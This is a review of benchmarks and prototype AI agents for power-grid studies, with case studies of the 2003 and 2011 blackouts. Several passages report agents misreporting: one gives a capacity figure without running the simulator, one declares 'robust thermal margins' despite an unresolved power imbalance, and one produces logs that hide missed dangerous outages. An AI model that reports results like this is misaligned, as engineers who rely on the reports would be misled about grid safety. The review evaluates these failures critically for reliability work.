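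The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so a score of 0.97 on one does not contradict 39% or even 73.5% on the other. Being able to run code is probably the main reason for the gap in calculations. Trashchenkov's main round also used strong agents, while the 39% is an average that includes several small models. His tasks are compact, with networks of a few buses, and the files list the constraints the agent must satisfy. His marking is more lenient in giving partial credit for workable but imperfect schedules, but stricter on exact calculations, which must be within about 0.1%, compared with 2% in PS-HalluBench.

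The benchmarks also differ in whether they include questions that have no answer. Trashchenkov's generator keeps a new case only if his reference solver can solve it, so an agent that always gives an answer is not penalized for doing so. In PS-HalluBench, the same agent would fail 21 questions. High scores on the 41 tasks are good evidence that an agent can calculate from complete data, but no evidence that it would notice an incomplete study case.

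### A wrong answer in the marking program

One of the new cases exposed a mistake in the benchmark. The three agents had to locate a fault on a distribution feeder using indicators along the line, which register when fault current passes through them. All three chose the same section, which fitted the indicator readings and the pattern of customer complaints, but the marking program counted a different section as correct.

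The agents were right, and a simplified example shows how the program went wrong. On a feeder that runs from a substation past indicators A, B and C, in that order, a fault between A and B draws current from the substation past A but not as far as B. The program was written as if the indicator at the far end of the faulty section, in this case B, would register too. If only A registers, the program therefore places the fault between the substation and A, but a fault there would not send current past A.

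Trashchenkov had checked the marking program against a reference solver, a second program that produces reference answers. But both used the same function to predict the indicator readings. The solver looked for the section whose predicted readings matched the data, and the marking program confirmed the match. The two would have agreed even if the function's predictions were wrong, so the check could test whether the solver searched properly but not whether the physics was right.

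Only an answer from outside the shared code could expose the mistake. Trashchenkov has since described checks against answers derived by hand from the governing formulas, but they cover only three of the 41 task types. A utility that builds a checker for its agents should also test it against a few small cases that an engineer has solved on paper.

He also recommends investigating the test itself whenever every agent fails in the same way. Doing so uncovered several badly specified tasks as well as the faulty program. However, a shared failure doesn't prove that the test is wrong. Every agent also failed the electric-vehicle task, and inspection showed that the task was sound and the agents were wrong. As tasks get harder, agents will more often fail sound tasks in the same way, so shared failures will become weaker evidence of a faulty test.

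### Reading rules and manuals

In the two-line example, the agent calculated correctly but misread the load-loss table, so being able to run code would not have helped. No published test appears to measure how often models misread NERC's standards in this way. The closest evidence comes from questions about utility work, foreign grid codes and synthetic rules for equipment.

EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) reports results on questions written and reviewed by 94 specialists across 35 areas of the power industry. Leading models scored 83–86% on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by about 27 points when they had to write their own answers, and on expert-level questions the top models scored only 46–71%. The written answers are the better guide to an agent's work, since an agent interpreting a standard is not given a list of readings that includes the correct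 one. Web search raised scores by only 2–4% and sometimes returned misleading material.

These scores are already old. GPT-5 scored highest, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*. Newer models may do better, and EPRI adds them to its online *Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as it tests them. The EPRI Journal advises utilities to keep expert review for compliance-critical work and to test the search step separately from the model.

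*GridCodex* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows why the search step should be tested separately. The Huawei team used 148 questions about the grid codes (technical rules for connecting to and running a grid) of Hong Kong, the Netherlands, the European Union and Bangladesh. They first asked a model to answer without documents, then with ordinary retrieval, in which software searches a document library and passes the most relevant-looking extracts to the model. Their own version of retrieval looks up the technical terms in the question, rewrites the question and translates it into English before searching. It also groups and summarises related clauses so that a search can find rules that depend on each other.

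On the Dutch questions, the model scored 0.602 for answer quality without documents and 0.519 with ordinary retrieval, so the documents made its answers worse. Ordinary retrieval had found the necessary information for only about 10% of the questions. The improved search found it for 92%, and answer quality rose to 0.852.

More worryingly, the Dutch answers produced with ordinary retrieval scored 0.978 for faithfulness, which measures whether an answer agrees with the extracts the model received. The model reported the extracts accurately, but most of them were the wrong ones. A reviewer who compared each answer with its cited text would have found almost no discrepancies. To catch this error, the reviewer would have to check whether another clause governs the case, which takes much more knowledge of the code than checking a quotation.

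A larger model also improved answer quality on the Dutch questions, from 0.740 to 0.852, but faithfulness fell from 0.995 to 0.968. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger model drawing connections that were not explicitly in the documents. Some of these connections are necessary because grid codes are full of cross-references, but drawing them could also lead a model to infer a permission that the rule does not give.

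The quality scores combine accuracy, completeness and usefulness, so 0.852 does not mean that 85% of the answers were correct. The Qwen model that wrote the final answers also scored them, so the scores may be too high, although the model had experts' reference answers for comparison. Huawei has not published the questions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

Slavchev, Keller and colleagues, in *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, used a measure that is even less suited to checking answers about rules. They trained a small model on textbook material, and its answers scored 0.77 for similarity of meaning to the reference text. A similarity score could easily rate "the planner may cut load" and "the planner may not cut load" almost the same.

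### Applying a rule once and many times

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could find a rule and apply it correctly. Its records cover 761 imaginary devices, with 2,044 rules about when a reading indicates a fault. The models could search the files and run Python, using up to 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question.

In one group of 90 questions, the model had to find a fault report, decide from its wording whether the device was under high, low or normal load, and adjust the alarm threshold. For example, one report described low load, for which the policy multiplied the original threshold by 1.2, raising it from 85 °C to 102 °C. If a report contained signs of both high and low load, "low" took precedence. This rule is the closest any of these tests comes to an exception in a standard, but Wang and colleagues stated it in the question, so a model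 was unlikely to miss it. GLM-5.3 got 96.7% of these questions completely right, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, 6.7%.

Scores were much lower when the models had to analyse and compare three to five devices. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 48.7%, and no other model exceeded 13.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 60% of the three-device questions right but only 40% of those with five. The time limit may explain part of this drop, because the model ran out of time on almost half of the five-device questions. The marking was also strict, as one wrong field failed the whole question. GPT-5.6 Sol filled in 74% of the individual fields correctly.

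Strict marking is appropriate for grid studies, where one missed overload can invalidate the conclusion. Suppose an agent applies a rule correctly 96.7% of the time and its errors are independent. It has an 85% chance of getting all of five lines right, but only about a 3% chance of getting all of 100 right. It would be safer for the agent to write the rule as a program and run it on every line, since an engineer would then have only one piece of logic to check.

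Errors over exceptions, footnotes and jurisdiction have hardly been measured. None of these studies gives a separate score for rules that a footnote changes. Shi and colleagues report results for four jurisdictions, but they told the model that had no documents which region each question concerned, and they did not count how often a model applied one region's rule in another. The Netherlands would be a good place to test for this mistake, because national and EU rules both apply there.

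None of these tests measures whether a model uses a superseded version of a standard, even though old versions remain online and are probably in the models' training data. A tester could build such a test from NERC's documents by putting TPL-001-5, which has a faulty cross-reference, in a library with the corrected TPL-001-5.1 and asking whether an overload in a planned-outage study needs a remedy. The tester could then ask about cutting load after a busbar fault, once for a 138 kV system and once for a 345 kV system, to see whether the agent notices that the table's entry has changed.

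## Experiments with agents that run simulators

An agent that uses a simulator for the calculations still has to choose which cases to run, notice failed runs and report the results accurately. Two benchmarks from the PowerAgent community test how well agents do this, one with double outages and the other with short circuits and a faulty plant model. Several groups have also built prototype agents with automatic checks for wrong numbers, and they have mostly tested these agents themselves.

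### Finding the worst double outages

In PowerAgentBench-SS, Mylonas and colleagues gave agents a standard test network with 39 buses and 46 lines and transformers. Any two of the 46 can fail together, which makes 1,035 pairs. The agent had to find the pairs whose loss would overload the rest of the network most severely, but it could simulate only 80 pairs and report at most 20. The simulation limit imitates a study of a real grid, where nobody can run every pair, although a computer could run all 1,035 pairs of this small network very quickly.

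The agent had six tools. One summarised the network, and two ranked the pairs quickly without simulating them. The loading ranking started with the pairs that were most heavily loaded before they failed. The redistribution ranking used a rough estimate of how their power would spread over the remaining lines. A fourth tool simulated the pairs the agent chose, and each counted towards the limit of 80. The fifth adjusted generators to relieve overloads, and the sixth submitted the agent's report.

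A scoring program that the agent cannot see simulates all 1,035 pairs and identifies the worst 20. It also reads the evidence log, so it can tell whether the agent simulated a pair before reporting it. If $W$ is the set of the worst 20 pairs, $S$ the pairs the agent simulated and $R$ the pairs it reported, then

$$\text{found recall} = \frac{|S \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{evidence-backed recall} = \frac{|R \cap S \cap W|}{|W|}$$

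Suppose an agent simulates 12 of the worst 20 pairs but reports only nine of them. Its found recall is 0.60 and its evidence-backed recall is 0.45. If it also reports two of the worst 20 that it never simulated, those guesses don't raise either score.

| Method | Pairs simulated | Found recall | Evidence-backed recall | Severity of worst pair found (true worst = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.961 |
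| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.903 |
| Command-R | 19 | 0.131 | 0.019 | 0.957 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.830 |
| Script: loading ranking | 80 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 1.000 |
| Script: redistribution ranking | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.903 |
| Script: random choice | 80 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.932 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the four language models but found only 6 of the worst 20 pairs on average. A script that simulated the first 80 pairs in the loading ranking found about 10. GPT-5.5 had the same ranking among its tools, so it could have matched the script by simulating the same pairs.

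GPT-5.5's recall also varied much more than the script's, with a standard deviation of 0.214 across eight patterns of demand and generation, compared with 0.024 for the script. One standard deviation either side of GPT-5.5's average is a range of about 2 to 10 of the 20 worst pairs. Each language model apparently ran once under each pattern, so the results don't show how much of the variation came from the model's own randomness.

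Qwen3.5 followed the procedure perfectly, using all 80 simulations, repeating none and reporting only pairs it had simulated. Yet it found fewer than 2 of the worst 20 pairs, about as many as random choice would find. Its scores exactly match those of the script that used the redistribution ranking, so it probably just worked down that ranking. An engineer reading its log would find evidence for every reported pair but no sign that most of the worst 20 were missing.

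Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but called the submit tool in only one of the eight tests, so its evidence-backed recall fell to 0.019. This failure is less dangerous than Qwen3.5's incomplete list because an engineer would immediately notice that there was no report.

None of the language models tried to relieve the overloads by adjusting generators. The task made this optional, so the result doesn't show that they were unable to. A script that did adjust generators reduced the average severity of the worst 20 pairs by only 7.7%.

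### The false-safe rate

Leaving a dangerous pair out of a report does harm if the engineer assumes that every unlisted pair is safe. Mylonas and colleagues therefore define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs that the agent did not both simulate and report:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{|D \setminus (R \cap S)|}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of dangerous pairs, defined as the most severe 5%, or 52 of the 1,035. The agent may report only 20 pairs, so it always misses at least 32 of the 52, and its false-safe rate cannot fall below 0.615. Even a method that simulated all 1,035 pairs could do no better. A reader who didn't know about this limit would think that an agent with a rate of 0.7 had done badly.

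The researchers define the rate but publish no values for it, though their other results limit what it could be. GPT-5.5 reported an average of 6 of the worst 20 pairs, all of which count as dangerous. Its other reported pairs may or may not have been among the 52 dangerous ones, so its average rate must be between 0.615 and 0.885. For the loading script, the range is 0.615 to 0.80.

The rate does not quite measure false-safe conclusions, because an agent that lists the 20 worst pairs it found has not claimed that the other 1,015 are safe. The definition of danger is also relative, so 52 pairs would count as dangerous even in a grid with no overloads. To measure false-safe conclusions directly, a tester could define danger by the grid's operating limits, let the agent report any number of pairs and have it mark each one safe, unsafe or untested. After 80 simulations, most of the other 955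 pairs should be marked "untested", unless a reliable screening method had ruled them out.

All the results also depend on a simplified calculation known as DC power flow, which engineers use for alternating-current grids despite its name. It sets every voltage to its nominal value, ignores losses and reactive power, and approximates the flow from bus $i$ to bus $j$ as

$$P_{ij} \approx \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

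where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the voltage angles and $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance. The simulator can solve these equations directly, without the repeated guessing that a full power flow needs. An agent in this test therefore never has to interpret a power flow that fails to converge, and it cannot find a pair whose loss would make voltages collapse. Mylonas and colleagues warn that the simplified model is no replacement for a full security analysis. They plan to extend the benchmark to full power flow and larger networks, and they don't regard the present scores as a final ranking of models.

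### Repairing a solar-plant model

Agents need other skills for dynamic studies, which cover the seconds after a disturbance. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave agents a faulty simulation model of a solar plant. Four of its controller gains, which set how strongly the plant reacts to a change in voltage or reactive power, were far too high. The model failed all eight quality tests. In the low-voltage test, the simulated plant stopped supplying power for about 19 seconds.

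The agent could run the tests in PSS/E, read the results and change the four gains up to five times. Software blocked edits to anything else. Each language model attempted the repair ten times. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time, usually with a single change, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded nine times. Because the software enforced the limits, these results don't show whether the agents would have kept to them otherwise.

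The researchers report no scripted baseline, and this repair may not need a language model. Opus 4.8's median repair changed the four gains from 10, 50, 10 and 50 to 1, 5, 1 and 5. A script that divided all four by ten would probably also have passed.

Passing the tests does not make the model accurate. Sonnet 4.6 typically set the gains to 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 3.5, which also passed. At most one of these sets can match the controller in a given plant. If the real controller still has the high gains, the repaired file shows the plant behaving better than it does, and every later study that uses the file will rely on the wrong gains. Someone has to change the plant's settings to match the file or get the correct values from the plant's owner. Zhang and colleagues list the fit between simulated and reference waveforms as a possible measure, but their published results cover only pass rates, numbers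 of changes and final gains.

### Ranking short circuits

In a second task, Zhang and colleagues gave agents ten short circuits at different places, lasting 20 to 200 milliseconds. The agents looked up similar cases in a store of earlier simulations and used them to estimate how severe each fault would be. They then ranked the ten faults and simulated the top three in PowerFactory. Finally, they tested whether adding synchronous condensers, rotating machines that support voltage, would help.

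A run counted as successful if the agent completed all the steps, chose the three worst faults, recognised that one of them made the grid unstable, and tested only permitted remedies. Over ten runs each, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 nine times each, and Haiku 4.5 seven times. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they could not operate PowerFactory, rather than because they misjudged the faults.

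The severity score runs from 0 to 1. An unstable grid scores 1, and all the models gave the unstable fault that score. Their median estimates for the other two critical faults were less consistent:

| | Line 05–06, 200 ms | Bus 05, 180 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 0.053 | 0.0342 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 0.0356 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.043 | 0.0356 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.040 | 0.0372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.0350 |
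| Haiku 4.5 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The researchers don't say explicitly whether the agents made these estimates before simulating, but the order of the steps implies that they did. The remedy results also suggest this. To test remedies, the agents had to run new simulations, and the five models' severity scores agree almost exactly, as they should when the same simulator solves the same case.

For the fault on line 05–06, all five models' estimates were too low, by 15% to 36%. The models also predicted too high a minimum voltage. At bus 05, four of the five estimates were slightly too high, so the models do not always underestimate. But a shared underestimate can be serious because the agent uses the estimates to choose which faults to simulate. If it had wrongly ranked the line 05–06 fault fourth, it would never have run the simulation that could correct the mistake.

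The score can also be misleading. It averages voltage violations over all the buses, so the line 05–06 fault scores only 0.053 even though the voltage at one bus falls to 66% of nominal. An agent that reported only the score would omit a severe local problem.

### Checks built into the prototypes

Giving an agent a simulator does not guarantee that it will use it. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, describes asking an agent how much load one bus of a 118-bus test network could take. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without running anything. The simulator put the limit at 3.9 MW. (Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is a separate system with almost the same name.)

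To prevent this, Shamseldein made the tool call compulsory. If a user asks about capacity and names a bus, a fixed program starts a capacity search without involving the language model. The search might begin by testing 250 MW, then try 375 MW if the grid passes or 125 MW if it fails. It keeps halving the range until it finds the limit to within 1 MW, which takes eight or nine studies for a range of 500 MW. The forced search works well for questions that the program recognises, but it may miss those phrased in a way that the developer did not expect.

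Some systems also limit what the agent may change. Shamseldein's agent can propose equipment that supports voltage but cannot rearrange the network. RTE's tool server, pypowsybl-mcp, restricts an agent to a fixed list of functions. Rojas and colleagues distinguish tools that only read or calculate from tools that change something, such as a schedule or a control setting. They recommend requiring a simulation, a rule check or a person's approval before an agent uses the second kind.

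She and her colleagues also check the agent's code before it runs. One program looks for syntax errors, and another checks that the code loads the right kind of case file and finds equipment identifiers correctly. If the code still crashes, the user can ask a second language model to repair it, and that model can keep trying until the code runs. But code that runs can still be wrong. In one example, a script looked for a local file that did not exist, and the repair loaded the simulator's built-in copy of the network instead. That was the right file for a test network, but at a utility the same kind of repair could replace the company's study case with a different one and remove the error message that would have alerted the engineer.

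After a run, the agent in *GridMind* checks that the solution is physically consistent. The solver must have converged, with a power imbalance of less than 0.0001 per unit (0.01 MW on the usual 100 MVA base). If the run fails this check, the agent may adjust the solver's tolerances, try another algorithm or ask the user. Loosening a tolerance is risky because it can make a bad solution look acceptable, so an engineer should at least be able to see that the agent changed it.

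Some consistency checks need no simulator. Rojas and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o reported 900 W of active power, 913.2 VA of apparent power and 100 var of reactive power. The first two figures imply a reactive power of $\sqrt{913.2^2 - 900^2}$, or about 155 var, so the three figures are inconsistent.

The next check compares the written report with the solver's output. Under Rojas and colleagues' solver-grounded rule, software compares each reported number $r_k$ with the corresponding tool result $z_k$ and accepts it only if

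$$|r_k - z_k| \le \epsilon_k$$

They suggest a tolerance $\epsilon_k$ of 0.001 per unit for voltages and 1% for line flows. Shamseldein's version is much cruder. It searches the answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW" and adds a warning if the agent has not used an analysis tool in that turn. An invented number therefore gets no warning if the agent has run any analysis in that turn, even an unrelated one. Neither method is enough to check a conclusion such as "the grid is secure", which contains no number to compare. Rojas and colleagues recognise that an agent can call the solver correctly and still omit a violation or overstate what a result proves.

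When a check fails, the agent should stop, explain what went wrong and give no result, which Rojas and colleagues call safe failure. Shamseldein intends his agent to send the case to a person if the solver does not converge, an input is missing or the agent cannot trace a number.

### A warning that did not stop the study

In an example in the appendix to *GridMind*, an agent detected a power imbalance but continued its analysis. After solving the 118-bus network, it reported that demand was 4,242 MW but generation was only 3,868 MW, and advised the user to investigate. The 374 MW gap is about 37,000 times the stated tolerance. The agent then analysed 186 outages, found no overloads and reported that the grid had "robust thermal margins".

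The missing power may be only a reporting error. The agent's summary lists 53 generators, while a table in the same paper lists 54 for this network. If the summary left out the generator that balances the grid, the solution itself could have been correct. But the agent did not confirm this before continuing.

The loadings look suspicious too, because the most heavily loaded line carried only 4% of its rating with everything in service. Few real grids have that much spare capacity on every line, so the study case probably contained placeholder ratings. If so, the absence of overloads does not show that the lines can carry their loads safely, even if every number came straight from the solver. This is the same kind of error as the old 190 MVA rating in the two-line example, but on a larger scale.

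The paper's main results for the same network are quite different. With five of the six language models, the agent found a maximum overload of 137%, and with GPT-5 Mini it found 165%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the models' design and training, but the loading after a given outage does not depend on which model requested the calculation. GPT-5 Mini's list of the five most critical lines included one that the others lacked. The other models may have missed the worst outage, or GPT-5 Mini may have made a mistake. The developers had no reference answer for this test, though a script that ran all 186 outages and sorted the results would have provided one.

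### How much the developers' tests prove

In each of these tests, the developers wrote the questions and graded their own system:

| Developer | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamseldein | 50 requests on a 118-bus network | None for the full set | Agent chose the right action in 84% |
| Shamseldein | 8 capacity questions for each of two models | Same agent without two of the checks | No invented numbers either way |
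| *GridMind* | Cheapest generator schedule for 118 buses, six models | Reference solver | 100% success |
| She and colleagues | 100 studies of three steps each | Language model without reference material | 100% passed, against 0% |
| She and colleagues | 164 studies of three steps each | Same agent before its rules changed | 100% passed, against 61% |
| Rojas and colleagues | 160 altered power-flow cases | Language model without a solver | Errors close to zero, against large ones |

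Shamseldein's 84% measures how often the agent chose the right tool or correctly used none, not whether the study reached the right conclusion. The agent scored lowest, at 50%, on four edge cases such as an invalid bus number. It also did fairly poorly on requests that already contained all the necessary information, scoring 62.5% for new loads and 75% for new generation. In most of these errors, the agent asked for confirmation it did not need. For all eight complete requests for new loads, GPT-4o asked questions instead of running a study.

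The experiment with the checks switched off was the most direct test of whether they work, but it was inconclusive. Both models used the capacity tool every time without being forced to, so the checks would have had no invented numbers to prevent. With only eight questions per model, the true rate of invented numbers could still be as high as about 30%. The checks did cut DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 seconds to 28.

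She and colleagues used their agent's failures to write new rules, then repeated the same 164 studies, and the pass rate rose from 61% to 100%. This shows that they fixed the problems they had found, but not how the agent would do on new studies. The original 61% was also too low, because in nearly all the failures the agent's code was correct in substance but did not match the pattern that the marking program expected. Like Trashchenkov, the developers recommend checking whether the marking program is at fault before changing the agent.

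Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that calls a solver should reproduce the solver's answer, and that what matters is how often the language model corrupts it. In another of their tests, on scheduling electric vehicle charging, the agent matched the solver on all 20 days, while language models without the solver left at least 7.5 times as much energy undelivered.

One of their power-flow measures does not test whether the agent reported the flows correctly. They calculated the power imbalance for the language model alone from the flows it reported, but for the agent they used the solver's own solution, before the results reached the language model. The agent's imbalance of less than a millionth of a megawatt therefore shows only that the solver works.

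### Errors the checks miss

The two-line example allows a comparison of the checks. The correct loading after an outage was 106% of the emergency rating, but the agent could wrongly report 53%, 95% or 94%. The first row adds a number that the agent invents.

| Error | Forced tool call | Comparison with solver output | Convergence and power balance | Restricted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented loading, no simulation | Prevents it | Catches it | No run to check | No effect |
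| 53%: the outage removed no line | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | No effect |
| 95%: the rating is out of date | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | No effect |
| 94%: the agent cut off a firm customer | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Prevents it if demand is locked |

These checks are good at catching fabricated numbers but poor at catching a correct calculation on the wrong inputs, because the solver did produce the 53%, 95% and 94%, and each solution balances. The independent program that She and colleagues used in their tests could catch the 53%, since it would remove the right line and get a different answer. But it would remove the right line because the developers had specified every step in advance. In a real study, an engineer would have to specify the outage separately from the agent.

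An agent can act on a misread rule unless someone has already turned the correct reading into a restriction, and the restriction may itself be wrong. By default, Shamseldein's agent rejects a project only if it causes a new failure in the outage tests, so a project that worsened an existing overload from 105% to 130% could pass. The agent has an optional stricter setting, but Shamseldein says a utility would have to adjust it because grid operators differ in how they treat existing problems. He also lists the emergency limit as "Rate B 110%" in his acceptance criteria. If that means 110% of the emergency rating, the agent would accept the 106% loading in the two-line example.

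The developers acknowledge many of these limits. Rojas and colleagues write that even a trusted tool can be wrong and that engineers must still verify its input assumptions, as they do today. Shamseldein notes that nobody has compared his agent's results with authoritative utility studies on large, realistic cases. Zhang and colleagues describe their benchmark as a first step and expect that users could make agents more reliable by adding retries, checks on tool calls or votes across repeated runs. Those additions would help with random mistakes but not with an outdated rating used in every run.

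Rojas and colleagues' verification step can include any number of conditions, so a utility could add some that cover inputs. The step could then require the date and source of every rating that affects the conclusion, and compare the demand served before and after each outage. None of these developers reports testing an agent on a study case with a deliberately outdated rating, which would be easy to do.

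## Past disturbances in which data or models were wrong

This section covers two blackouts, in 2003 and 2011, and a series of sudden losses of solar power in Texas in 2021 and 2022. No AI agent took part in any of these events. Investigators reconstructed the blackouts almost minute by minute, so we can see who was working from old data and what they concluded from it. Inferences about what an agent would have done in their place appear under separate headings.

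### August 2003: two control rooms with old information

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the US cost. The disturbance began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. Staff at FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored the grids of several utilities and were responsible for warning them about dangerous conditions.

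MISO relied on a state estimator, which normally ran every five minutes, and on contingency software that started from the estimator's output. If the estimator's model shows a line as in service when it is out, the measured flows don't fit the model, and the estimator either fails to solve or gives a solution with a large mismatch.

The estimator gave a large mismatch at about 12:15 because another utility's 230 kV line was out and nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have sent the line's status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes so he could work on the problem, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

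MISO staff noticed around 14:40, but by then the estimator had the wrong status for a second line. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02, and its status was not linked to the estimator automatically either. An engineer suspected this line, but at 15:09 a MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. He kept trying to solve the model with the line included until about 15:29, when the operator phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, to check. MISO had working contingency results again at 15:41. The Task Force found that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid; the outage mattered only because the line's wrong status stopped MISO's software from working.

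FirstEnergy's alarm software froze shortly after 14:14, and the system had no alarm to report that failure. The rest of the control system went on collecting valid measurements, but operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on alarms to know where to look. Computer staff restarted the server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and thought they had fixed it. The alarm program was still frozen, and they didn't ask the operators whether any alarms were coming in.

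| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones FirstEnergy at 14:32; FirstEnergy has no alarm and doesn't pursue it |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:19 | | AEP phones again; FirstEnergy's operator has had no alarms, so he sees no problem |
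| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips | MISO phones at 15:36 about what would happen if this line failed, not knowing that it has |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips and stays out | |
| 15:42 | | A FirstEnergy operator tells computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 15:45 | | AEP phones a third time; FirstEnergy now recognises that Star–South Canton is out |
| 15:56 | | PJM warns of an overload on the Sammis–Star line; FirstEnergy thinks AEP has lost equipment |
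| 16:06 | Sammis–Star trips and the cascade begins | |

According to the Task Force's simulations, until 15:05 the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Once the Harding–Chamberlin line was out, losing the Hanna–Juniper line would have loaded another line beyond its emergency rating. Under the rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to return to a secure condition. Hanna–Juniper tripped after 26 minutes, while FirstEnergy's operators still didn't know that Harding–Chamberlin was out.

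MISO also had a separate tool for monitoring key points on the grid. Its model still had Harding–Chamberlin in service after 15:05, so it wrongly predicted that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause no overload. This was arguably worse than the estimator's failure, because the tool seemed to be working and nobody had reason to investigate it. When the estimator failed, an engineer spent most of an hour looking for the cause.

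Correct data might not have prevented the blackout. The three FirstEnergy lines tripped because they hit overgrown trees while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, which no power flow would have predicted. A line's rating assumes that the space beneath it is clear, so in a sense these ratings were wrong too. FirstEnergy had also neglected its long-term planning studies and did not routinely run a contingency analysis after losing a line or power plant. By 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

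### An agent in the 2003 control rooms (inference)

An agent at MISO would have started from the same model, with the same wrong line status, and might have found the first error, as the analyst did. It might also have made things worse. *GridMind*'s agent may adjust a solver's tolerances when a run fails, and a looser tolerance could have let the estimator accept a solution based on the wrong line status. Instead of knowing that it had no contingency results, MISO would then have had results that looked valid.

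An agent could have helped by comparing records. PJM knew that the Stuart–Atlanta line was out, and one phone call settled a question that had held up the estimator for about 50 minutes. A program that compared MISO's list of lines with PJM's every five minutes would have found the discrepancy by about 14:07, if PJM's list was current and MISO could access it. The program would need a language model only if the two organisations used different names for the same equipment, which is quite likely. Matching inconsistent names is tedious for people and hard to script, so an agent might be worth using for that.

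At FirstEnergy, an agent that read only the alarm log would have repeated the operators' mistake. An empty log looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has frozen, just as an empty violations table may mean the software solved no outages. An agent that could read the line measurements directly would have had a good chance of finding the open lines, since those data stayed valid. It could also have combined AEP's three phone calls with the three from the Perry nuclear plant's operator. But the simplest fix is a short script that sounds a warning when no alarm has arrived for, say, ten minutes.

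Agents could easily make the forgotten-trigger mistake too. An agent that changes a setting to investigate a fault may end its session, or reach the limit of the text it can hold at once, before changing the setting back. Its evidence log would include the change, so a separate program could check that the agent had reversed every temporary change.

### September 2011: generators that were not running

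The blackout of 8 September 2011 cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. A customer is usually one meter, so more people than that lost power. The blackout started at 15:27 with the loss of one 500 kV line, Hassayampa–North Gila, according to a joint report by the US energy regulator, FERC, and the standards body, NERC (2012). The grid should have survived this loss, since the same line had tripped that July without causing a cascade.

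The line was carrying 1,391 MW, which immediately moved to other routes. About 12% of it, roughly 170 MW, went through the 92 kV network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a Southern California utility. Power enters that network through two transformers at Coachella Valley, among others. Each had a normal rating of 150 MVA and an emergency rating of 165 MVA, and a relay would disconnect it if its load stayed above 190.5 MVA. The load rose to 195 MVA, 130% of the normal rating, and both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. Other equipment then failed in turn, and within 11 minutes the whole San Diego area had lost power.

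IID had studied the day in advance, using up-to-date data for its own grid and a standard case for all other grids. The standard case represented heavy summer demand with nearly every power plant running, but owners start taking plants out of service for maintenance in September.

| | IID's study for 8 September | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A group of generators in Mexico, over 600 MW | Running | Out for maintenance |
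| Generation in the affected area | Over 1,000 MW too high | |
| Flow on Hassayampa–North Gila | 1,118 MW | 1,391 MW |
| Effect of losing that line on the two transformers | Loading stays below the trip point | Both trip |

The transformers tripped at a loading only about 4.5 MVA above the relay setting. A study that underestimated that loading by 3% would have shown them staying connected, and IID's study underestimated the flow on the 500 kV line by 20%.

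The western grid's reliability coordinator made a similar mistake with different data. Its next-day study depended on the planned power transfers between neighbouring areas, which most companies submitted once, at 10:00 the day before, and did not update. The study didn't show the transformers tripping. After the blackout, the coordinator reran the study with the actual transfers, and it did show them tripping. This is unusually direct evidence about stale data, because changing the data reversed the result. Still, nobody could have known the exact transfers a day ahead, so better forecasts might have corrected only part of the error.

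The neighbouring operators left the 92 kV network out of their next-day studies. NERC's standards generally applied to equipment at 100 kV and above, and the coordinator did not actively monitor the Coachella Valley transformers because one side of them was below that threshold. A voltage threshold is a convenient way to decide which equipment a rule covers, but it shows little about where power will flow, and this network ran in parallel with two major transmission routes.

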